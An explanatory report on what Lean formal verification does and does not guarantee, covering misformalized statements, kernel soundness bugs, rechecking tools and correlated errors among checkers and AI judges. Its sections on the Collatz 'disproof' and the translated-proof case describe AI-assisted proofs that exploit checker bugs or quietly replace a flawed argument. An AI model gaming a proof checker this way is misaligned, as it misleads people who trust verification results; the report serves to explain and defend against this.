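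Some projects formalize the main theorem but assume earlier results instead of proving them. In *The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimensions up to 56*, Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026) proved a classification of certain highly symmetric curved spaces and wrote about 240,000 lines of Lean to check the core of it. Their formal theorem takes up to 17 results from the literature as hypotheses. If one of those is false as written in Lean, the theorem may be vacuous. It would also be vacuous if no space satisfied the formal definitions, and they haven't ruled this out because they haven't constructed an example in Lean.

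A short table can prevent many misunderstandings about what a formal proof covers. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) includes one that matches its main results to the Lean theorems that prove them and notes where the two differ. For example, one formal definition requires every point of a network to have at least 7 connections, while the prose version requires at least 5. The difference is harmless in this paper because every point in its random networks has more than 7 connections.

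### A verified theorem with an unverified proof

Lean can confirm a theorem without confirming the prose proof that supposedly led to it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, started with an easy theorem: if $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$, then $p(x) \ge 0$ whenever $x \ge -1$. They wrote a deliberately bad proof, which factors the polynomial as

$$p(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2$$

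and asserts that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong. At x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) is 1. The first factor is also negative for every x below 1.

They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into a Lean proof. It returned a proof that compiled and used the correct factorization, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, which is nonnegative for x ≥ −1. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the original argument is still wrong. A user who saw only that the code compiled could easily conclude that Lean had confirmed the original argument.

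This is predictable from how AI systems usually do such work. The model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, but Lean does not check how closely the code follows the prose. If the prose is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding another proof.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI formalized the theorem that solutions of the three-dimensional equations for incompressible fluids can blow up in finite time. Scientific American explains this as the fluid's speed becoming infinite at some points, and reports that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". That description is reasonable for the theorem as formalized, but the precise result also depends on details that this summary omits, including the starting conditions, any outside force on the fluid, and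 what counts as a solution. The top-level Lean theorem and its definitions contain these details.

The paper's intermediate estimates are a different matter. One of them concerns an equation $N\varphi = F$ on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined), where N combines the two first derivatives. It bounds the solution $\varphi = N^{-1}F$ in terms of F. Write $\|G\|_{C^r}$ for the largest size that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The paper and the closest Lean theorem then give

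$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}}, \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}.$$

The Lean version is weaker, because it needs control over one more derivative of F. Lean therefore hasn't verified the paper's estimate, but a reader can check it by hand. Split F into waves with frequencies k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency k has size at most about $(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}$. Solving the equation can enlarge it by a factor of about $1+|k|$, and taking m derivatives by up to $(1+|k|)^m$. That leaves

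$$(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)} \cdot (1+|k|) \cdot (1+|k|)^m = (1+|k|)^{-3}.$$

In two dimensions, roughly r frequencies have a size near r, so the total behaves like the sum of $r \cdot r^{-3} = 1/r^2$, which is finite, and the paper's estimate looks right. The Lean proof gets its version from a general lemma that requires one more derivative.

The other mismatch occurs in a proof that two solutions of the equations must be identical, at a step that bounds the effect of pressure in a region of radius R. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two solutions. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference changes from place to place, and its proof uses different inequalities. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare, and the paper's own tools don't convert one into the other.

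They explicitly make no claim about whether OpenAI's prose proof is correct, and they warn in their abstract that formalization may offer no confidence in the original argument. That warning goes slightly too far. Every proof of a false theorem has a fatal error, so verifying the theorem removes one reason to doubt the prose proof. But verification can't show that each lemma in the paper is true or that the argument is valid, so anyone who wants to reuse the pressure bound still has to check it.

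Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program stops. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that always works, but individual formal statements can still be compared with the prose. After the researchers told GPT-6 Astra which estimate to examine, it described each mismatch in about three minutes.

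### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

One of OpenAI's August results has drawn an objection, and both sides cite Lean. The result concerns the von Neumann algebra of a group, which is an algebra of operators that can be built from any group. Alain Connes conjectured that for a particularly rigid class of infinite groups, the algebra determines the group. A counterexample would be two different groups in that class with the same algebra.

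Small groups outside the class show how an algebra can lose information about its group. Take the numbers 0 to 3, written with two binary digits, and add them either with carrying (ignoring any carry out of the second digit) or without. With carrying, 1 + 1 is 2, but without it any number added to itself gives 0, so the two groups are different. Their algebras are still the same, because each is four separate copies of the complex numbers. *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) describes OpenAI's construction as "binary-carry". The construction combines a fixed infinite group with different commutative groups. In the basic pair, only one of the two resulting groups has elements of order four.

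In September 2026 a Mathstodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), posted the abstract of a paper in which Nielsen calls OpenAI's disproof invalid. Nielsen reported tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean code and finding "two independent paths to failure". Nielsen formalized both obstructions in Lean without errors or missing proofs, and concluded that the conjecture "remains open".

If Lean accepts both OpenAI's code and Nielsen's, then each formal theorem follows from its own definitions, and the two can't contradict each other unless Lean or its axioms are inconsistent. Nielsen's objection can therefore succeed only if OpenAI's formal statement isn't the negation of Connes's conjecture, perhaps because a definition is wrong. If that statement is right, the two obstructions must be about something other than the groups OpenAI constructed. Error-free code on both sides can't settle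 which is the case, so a specialist has to compare the two sets of statements and definitions.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a point-by-point reply. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, treats the result as established and says that OpenAI's infinite family also answers the question of whether only finitely many groups can share an algebra.

Nielsen's conclusion that the conjecture remains open is correct only if Zhou's separate counterexample also fails. Zhou keeps the commutative group fixed and changes how the larger group acts on it, so an error in OpenAI's construction wouldn't necessarily affect Zhou's. Zhou's proof is in prose, with selected parts checked in Lean. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalized mathematics, lists a conditional formalization, which assumes some of what the proof needs. On this evidence the original conjecture is very probably false,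 even if Nielsen's objection is correct. Zhou distinguishes it from a narrower conjecture about groups called higher-rank lattices, which the counterexample doesn't refute.

### Ways to catch a misformalization

The most direct remedy is to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. This takes a minute for Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It can take weeks for newer subjects, because Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, doesn't yet contain the definitions. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The formal classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, scattered through the more than 250,000 lines it imports from a library. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups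 in that classification.

Software can at least find the lines a person needs to read. Yanahama and Sannai's tool starts from a theorem's statement and traces the definitions it uses, then the definitions those use, and so on. It skips anything used only in proofs, since Lean checks those. For one theorem about Brownian motion (random movement), this reduced the number of items to read from 227 to 14. The average reduction was 94 to 99 percent in three projects that consist mostly of proofs, but only 27 percent in a cryptography project that consists mostly of definitions. The tool relies on Mathlib's own definitions being right.

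Someone still has to read what is left, and some definitions need an expert to check them. Daura Serrano and colleagues had about 500 definitions of their own. From a sample that GPT-6 Astra reviewed, they estimated that 40 to 50 of the 500 would take significant work to verify.

Trying special cases is quicker. Testing the faulty sorting specification with the input 2, 1 and an empty output shows that it accepts a wrong answer. For a theorem, the equivalent is to prove that a familiar object satisfies the definitions. Like any test, trying special cases can miss faults. An earlier study that tested CLEVER's specifications on generated inputs flagged 18 of them, compared with 80 in the later audit.

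A reviewer can also try to prove the negation of a statement, or derive a contradiction from its hypotheses. Browning and colleagues told their AI auditors that they could look for a disproof or a suspiciously simple proof. While their project still assumed 48 results from the literature, Daura Serrano and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra spend several hours trying to refute one of them or to prove a stronger theorem than they thought possible. It found that two of the 48 were wrong. One was a correct translation of a false published claim, and the other didn't match its source. The researchers fixed both, then proved many of the assumptions.

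If such an attack fails, the statement may still be wrong, because the attack can't find a contradiction in a statement that is merely too weak, such as the sorting specification. Ordinary AI review instead raises too many objections. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for faults in 92 problems with known labels, it found 91 percent of the faults, but only 24 percent of its warnings were right. Newer models are probably better, but a person or a proof still needs to confirm each warning.

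A long proof that uses the definitions in the expected way is also good evidence that a theorem is correctly stated. Buzzard considers a formal proof by far the strongest evidence that the classification of finite simple groups is correctly stated. If one of the exceptional groups were defined wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. This reasoning is much weaker when a statement has an accidental extra hypothesis, because the hypothesis only makes the proof easier.

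Finally, two people or AI systems can formalize the same sentence separately and prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. Two versions can fail to match even when neither is wrong. For the 80 CLEVER tasks whose specifications and supporting definitions the audit found sound, Claude wrote new specifications from the English descriptions, in up to three rounds, and proved a match for 65. Many mismatches came from descriptions with more than one defensible reading, often about what a function should do with unusual inputs.

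Two specifications can also match when both are wrong. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both. This condition holds automatically if no program can satisfy either one, and Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest also requiring a working program that provably meets each specification. That would expose impossible requirements, but it wouldn't help when both writers leave out the same thing. If both forget that a sorting function has to keep its input's elements, a function that returns an empty list will satisfy both specifications, and Lean will accept a proof that they are equivalent.

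## Errors in proof checkers and in the unverified parts of a system

Even if a formal statement means exactly what its author intended, a proof assistant may accept an invalid proof of it, because proof assistants, like other programs, have bugs. The *trusted base* of a verification result is everything unverified that must work correctly for the result to hold. For a theorem in Lean, it includes some axioms, the program that checks the proof, the computer that runs the program, and the report that somebody ran it. For a verified program, it also includes the unverified code around the proved part.

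### From a source file to an accepted theorem

A Lean source file contains statements and instructions for proving them. Many of the instructions are tactics, small programs that search for a proof. The elaborator runs the tactics, expands the notation and fills in whatever the author left out. It produces a proof term, a complete and often very long expression, which the kernel then checks. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic.

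In Lean every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns a proof of A into a proof of B. When a term applies this function to an argument, the kernel computes the argument's type and accepts the step only if that type is A. If a buggy tactic supplies a proof of C instead, the kernel rejects the term. Errors in tactics therefore waste time but shouldn't produce false theorems. The elaborator still matters, because it determines what the notation in the statement means.

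The kernel depends on the compiler that turned its source code into a program and on a runtime that supplies memory and basic arithmetic while the program runs.

| Part of the trusted base | Example of an error | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms | The author assumes something false | List the axioms behind the theorem |
| Kernel | It skips a check on part of a term | Run a kernel that someone else wrote |
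| Compiler and runtime | They make a correct kernel miscalculate | Run a kernel written in another language |
| Hardware | A memory chip flips a bit | Repeat the check on another machine |
| Report | Nobody ran the check, or code in the proof faked its output | Rerun the check in isolation |

Repeating a check on a second machine helps catch random hardware faults. It may not catch a design fault, such as the division error in Intel's 1994 Pentium chips, unless the second machine's processor has a different design.

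Lean's logic could also be contradictory, but there are good reasons not to worry much about that. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates standard set theory into the kind of logic Lean uses, and translates a version of that logic back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) establishes a closer connection by proving that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean's logic exactly when it has one in set theory with these extra axioms. Set theory itself could be contradictory, but most prose proofs share that risk. These results are about the logic, not the software that implements it.

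### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It had no unfinished steps and Lean accepted it, but it exploited a bug in the kernel, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day.

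The bug concerned nested data types, such as a tree defined as a label and a list of smaller trees. To handle such definitions, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. Some arguments that played no part in the data disappeared from this type before the kernel had checked them. The kernel could therefore accept an argument of the wrong type, much as if it had accepted a proof of C where it needed a proof of A.

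De Moura calls this an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. The elaborator does check these arguments, so only code that sends a definition directly to the kernel could trigger the bug. De Moura thinks the suggestion to restrict such code is misguided, because an attacker could also write Lean's stored proof files directly or alter its memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions itself.

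The disproof also passed nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Nanoda had the check that was missing from the official kernel, but Kumar's copy was a week old and had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's bug had just become public, and Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

We can treat two checkers' bugs as unlikely to coincide only if nobody is searching for a proof that exploits both. A capable model that keeps trying until Lean accepts something is doing such a search, whether or not anyone intends it to cheat. The model will probably find a real proof first if the statement is true and fairly easy, but it can succeed only through an exploit if the statement is false.

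Suppose someone thinks the Collatz conjecture has a 1 percent chance of being false. Suppose also that a model has a 5 percent chance of finding a disproof if one exists, and a 5 percent chance of finding an exploit if none does. An accepted disproof then leaves the probability that the conjecture is false at 1 percent. If better checking cuts the chance of a successful exploit to 0.05 percent, an accepted disproof raises that probability to about 50 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a surprising theorem needs better checking than a routine one.

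### A contradiction from compiled code

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which includes a screenshot of the short "proof" with Lean's blue check marks next to it. Lean's kernel was not at fault this time.

Lean's kernel can evaluate an expression by working through the definitions step by step. Lean can also compile the expression, run it as an ordinary program and accept the result as an axiom. This second method, *native evaluation*, can be much faster, but it adds the compiler and some hand-written replacement code to the trusted base.

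Trail of Bits found that the two methods disagreed on a function that extracts part of a string. For an extremely large position, the result should be empty by definition, but the compiled code returned the entire string. Together, the two results imply that an empty string equals a nonempty one, which is a contradiction.

Trail of Bits discovered the problem while reviewing code with GPT-5.6. The Lean team merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report and fixed the disagreement five days after the report. Even before these fixes, a careful reader would have seen a warning sign in the list of axioms behind the "proof", which contains Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth with "native" in its name.

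Neither Trail of Bits nor de Moura reports that an established theorem depended on either bug. An ordinary proof is unlikely to have relied on either by accident, because one bug required code that bypassed the elaborator and the other required native evaluation at an absurd position in a string. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (October 2026) gives more direct evidence for Mathlib, reporting that a new kernel with a formal proof of its own consistency could check the whole library in about 100 seconds. That evidence doesn't cover the many AI-written proofs outside Mathlib.

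### More bugs in the same summer

The Collatz bug was one of several. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol a few days earlier. Exploiting it required hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and such code could already cheat in more direct ways. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists further fixes and says that some of the bugs could also affect checks run in a separate process. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found several of the bugs with AI.

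*Lean 4.33.1* (2026), The Lean Language Reference's notes for the 21 August release, lists two more serious kernel bugs and two problems outside the kernel.

| Fault | Where it was | What would have revealed a proof that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Some arguments escaped type checking | Official kernel | An up-to-date copy of nanoda |
| The result of a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | Official kernel | Nanoda |
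| A test for whether an expression is a proposition could go wrong | Official kernel and nanoda | Probably lean4lean, another kernel |
| A counter could overflow and corrupt memory | Lean's runtime | Nanoda, which doesn't use that runtime |
| Arithmetic on very large numbers could be wrong | Old versions of GMP, a number library | A kernel that doesn't use GMP |
| Compiled code disagreed with its definition | A string function | The list of axioms |

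People had started to search Lean's kernel with much stronger tools, so the burst of bug reports doesn't show that Lean had become less reliable. Each fix also makes the next exploit harder to find. But the reports do show that the official kernel's record before 2026 partly reflected how little anyone had attacked it.

### How to recheck a Lean proof

Buzzard proposes four questions about a Lean proof, especially one written by AI. Three are whether the code compiles, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether that statement is the intended one. The other, as quoted in Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, is "does the code exploit a bug in Lean’s official kernel?"

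Compiling a formal proof can be a serious obstacle to rechecking it. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard reports on Xena that the first machine used to compile it, Buzzard's own, ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to make any claims about the proof until it compiled, which required a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard also used a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do, because compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code, including code that deletes files.

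Lean code that compiles may still not prove its theorem. Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that blue check marks can appear next to a theorem that depends on an unproved lemma. The command `#print axioms` reveals this dependence because Lean treats every `sorry` as an axiom. It also reveals any use of native evaluation and any axioms the author has added.

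Listing axioms is enough when the author is honest and may make mistakes but isn't trying to get around the checker. A malicious file can insert a theorem without sending it to the kernel, or change the notation so that a statement no longer means what it appears to mean. The reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, and the Collatz disproof shows why that makes sense.

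The tool lean4checker catches the first of these tricks by replaying the stored proofs through the kernel. It relies on the stored files having a valid structure, and an attacker could supply files that don't.

For hostile proofs the manual recommends a tool called comparator. Suppose the user wants proof that the date function always returns a day from 1 to 366. The user writes this statement in a file with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the assistant submits a second file that contains the same statement and a proof. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox and exports the proof, so that code in the submission can't interfere with the check. It then confirms three things:

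- The statements in the two files match exactly, including all the definitions they use.
- Every kernel that the user has selected accepts the proof.
- The proof uses only permitted axioms.

In July, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the Collatz bug worked even against Comparator. An up-to-date second kernel would have stopped the Collatz disproof. Comparator also can't help if the user's own statement is wrong, and its protection depends on a secure sandbox.

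In Lean, a single command, `lake check --paranoid`, now rechecks a project in a sandbox with the official kernel and four others. It also runs a version of the official kernel that is designed to stop when memory becomes corrupted, instead of continuing with a wrong answer.

The strongest checks are hardest to apply to the largest proofs. Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines, but de Moura mentions one AI-era project with more than 50 million, and says the current method for running outside kernels doesn't scale to that size. A proof that long may therefore have to be checked by fewer kernels, even though it is also too long for anyone to read.

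### What another kernel adds

Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that external kernels are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that Lean's kernel contains too much. It handles complicated data types directly, whereas Isabelle and its relatives build them outside the kernel from a few simple principles. A mistake in that construction can't produce a contradiction, because their small kernels still check every step. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone mainly concerned with soundness, and acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

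The Collatz bug supports Paulson on this point, since it was in the code for nested data types. Several of the later fixes were in the same area. But building everything from simple principles takes a lot of work, which Paulson compares to breaking rocks.

As of 30 July, Paulson also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the other kernel bugs that OpenAI's search had found by then. This shows that a second kernel can catch real errors. But the errors were demonstrations by people looking for bugs, not false theorems that anyone had believed, so Paulson may still be right about everyday use.

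How much a second kernel adds to a recheck depends on how different it is from the first. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) introduced the first complete alternative to the official Lean 4 kernel. It could check all of Mathlib, though it was 20 to 50 percent slower. Its code for data types was translated from the official code, so it also had the Collatz bug. Nanoda was written separately, but it and the official kernel still shared the bug in the test for propositions.

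Another approach is to prove that a kernel is correct. Claude wrote a kernel called con-leche and a proof of its correctness, under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that for any collection of theorems con-leche accepts, there is a mathematical structure in which all of them are true. The theorems therefore can't contradict each other if set theory is consistent.

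This proof has its own trusted base. The official kernel checks it, so a kernel bug could in principle let through a false proof of con-leche's correctness. Con-leche also runs on Lean's compiler and runtime, which nobody has verified. To reduce the risk from these, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Lean's runtime and Rust's are unlikely to share exactly the same error, so agreement between the two versions is good evidence against such errors.

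### Bugs around verified programs

The correctness of a verified program depends on the proof checker and on everything the program uses when it runs. In early 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved parts of it correct. For example, they proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data.

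kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early, and asked it to look for vulnerabilities. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 test files by hand based on known zlib weaknesses. In 105.8 million runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs, both in places that the proofs don't cover.

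One error was in Lean's runtime, which requested n + 24 bytes of memory to store n bytes. If n is $2^{64}-1$, the largest number a 64-bit computer can normally represent, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes for data that could be far longer, so the program could write past the end of the reserved memory. This is the same kind of overflow as in binary search. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. Lean-zip's proofs didn't cover it because they treat an array as a mathematical object with no location in memory.

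The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads the headers of zip archives. Nobody had proved anything about this archive reader. If a header gave a tiny file's size as several exabytes, the program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the size in the header with the actual file.

The proofs are only part of the reason that 105.8 million runs produced no memory errors. Lean normally prevents programs from reading or writing outside an array, whether or not anyone has proved them correct, and the unverified archive reader had no memory errors of its own either. The tools also mainly checked for crashes and memory errors, so they could have missed a decompressor that returned the wrong data. The theorem is better evidence that the decompressor returns the right data.

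Errors at the boundary between verified and unverified code were a familiar problem before AI wrote verified code. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested three verified systems that coordinate several computers: IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most came from false assumptions at this boundary, and a testing tool focused on it could detect 13 of the 16. They found no errors in the verified protocols, although protocol errors are common in ordinary distributed systems.

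In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported finding more than 325 compiler bugs over three years by compiling random C programs with several compilers and comparing the outputs. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a formal proof that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. According to kirancodes.me, they found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes. They found errors in the optimization passes of every other compiler they tested, and spent about six years of processor time looking for them in CompCert's.

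CompCert is probably the best evidence that proofs prevent bugs in practice, because the same tests found many errors in compilers that did the same job without proofs. It also suggests where to look when a verified program fails. If the disputed date function had a formal proof and a music player still showed the wrong day, it would be better to check the clock that supplies the day count and the code that displays the result before checking the function itself.

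## How much confidence several checks add up to

Suppose the date function has passed its 20 tests and then passes a second check. The second pass is useful only if the second check tends to catch errors that the tests miss. If the two checks tend to go wrong on the same cases, they have *correlated errors*, and the second adds less confidence than its own error rate suggests.

Take two checks that each pass every true claim and 20 percent of false ones. If their errors are independent, both checks pass 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of false claims. If their errors have correlation r, the share is

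$$f^2 + r f(1-f),$$

which is 12 percent for f = 0.2 and r = 0.5. On its own, the second check catches 80 percent of false claims, but at this correlation it catches only 40 percent of those that got past the first. If the claim has a 0.7 probability of being true beforehand, the results are:

| Checks passed | False claims that pass | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 0.92 |
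| Two, independent | 4% | 0.98 |
| Two, r = 0.5 | 12% | 0.95 |
| Two, the second repeating the first | 20% | 0.92 |

A mediocre independent check can add more confidence than a good one whose errors overlap with those of the first check. If the first check passes 20 percent of false claims and an independent second check passes half, only 10 percent of false claims pass both.

For checks with different false-pass rates, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula

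$$f_1 f_2 + r\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}.$$

The share of false claims that pass two checks can't exceed the smaller of the shares that pass each one. When 10 percent pass one check and 5 percent pass the other, 0.5 percent will pass both if the checks are independent, but as many as 5 percent could if they aren't.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that the correlations between pairs of checks don't determine what a third check adds. If f = 0.2 and r = 0.5 for every pair, from 4 to 12 percent of false claims could pass all three checks, and at 12 percent the third check adds nothing.

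Checks can be correlated even if the checkers never communicate. Suppose a third of false claims contain an obscure error that each check independently misses 60 percent of the time, and every check catches the other two thirds. Then f is 0.2 and r is 0.5, because some errors are harder to find than others. Three such checks pass 7.2 percent of false claims, and further checks keep lowering the figure. More checks won't lower it if the correlation comes from a misconception that all the checkers share.

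More checks also mean more false alarms. If two checks each independently reject 10 percent of true claims, 19 percent of true claims fail at least one.

### Separately written programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's output in the hope that one team's mistake will be outvoted. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

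Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

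Programs from both universities shared faults, so the faults didn't come only from one teacher's bad habits. In one task, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. The points do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. Two programs with this fault failed 231 and 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

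Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that the student programmers had followed no prescribed development method, that 200 tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also claimed that their own experiments had given different results.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that the critics had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The 200 tests came on top of the students' own testing, and the programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments, where failure rates were reported. The best answer to the complaint about method was a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs. One of the critics took part, the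 method was close to the critics' own, and the results were also inconsistent with independent failures.

Knight and Leveson reported in their reply that a vote among three of their programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. They had not claimed that voting was useless, but if the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 1 failure in a million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the failure rates that aviation requires, because joint failures would be too rare to measure.

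In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points but computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

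Taking the majority answer of three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and any two good programs could outvote it. About 32 percent of the possible trios still failed, on roughly 416 inputs each. Presumably, at least two programs in most of these trios had made the circle mistake.

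Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern in programs that 12 models wrote for 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Changing the model helped more than changing the prompt, which made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, where a second opinion would be most valuable.

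### When AI models agree

Models also give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models on a multiple-choice exam with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, while random choices would match 33 percent of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

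A majority vote can be worse than the best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the estimate is

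$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

Kohli's nine judge models came from seven families and had an average correlation of 0.391, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time.

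The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. People often disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. The panel's figures might be better for claims about code or arithmetic, where there is less to interpret.

Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate agreement too, because they offer few wrong answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined questions on which the model Qwen2.5-14B consistently made the same error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that error on only 9.6 percent of them.

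Choosing a checker from another company may still help less than choosing a more accurate one. With f = 0.2, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that pass both checks from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Halving f and leaving r at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2 percent. Gorbett and colleagues, who used classifiers to read verdicts from the internal activity of 15 models, saw even less benefit from pairing models from different families. This lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

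They also describe finding some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by asking each model about a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both "the function works on 31 December 2008" and "the function fails on 31 December 2008" must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error. But this method can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

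### Models that check their own work

A model that reviews its own answer can easily repeat the reasoning that led to an error. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), models judged answers to mathematical, logical and factual questions. Using a model to filter out wrong answers helped least when it judged its own answers and most when it judged answers from another model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

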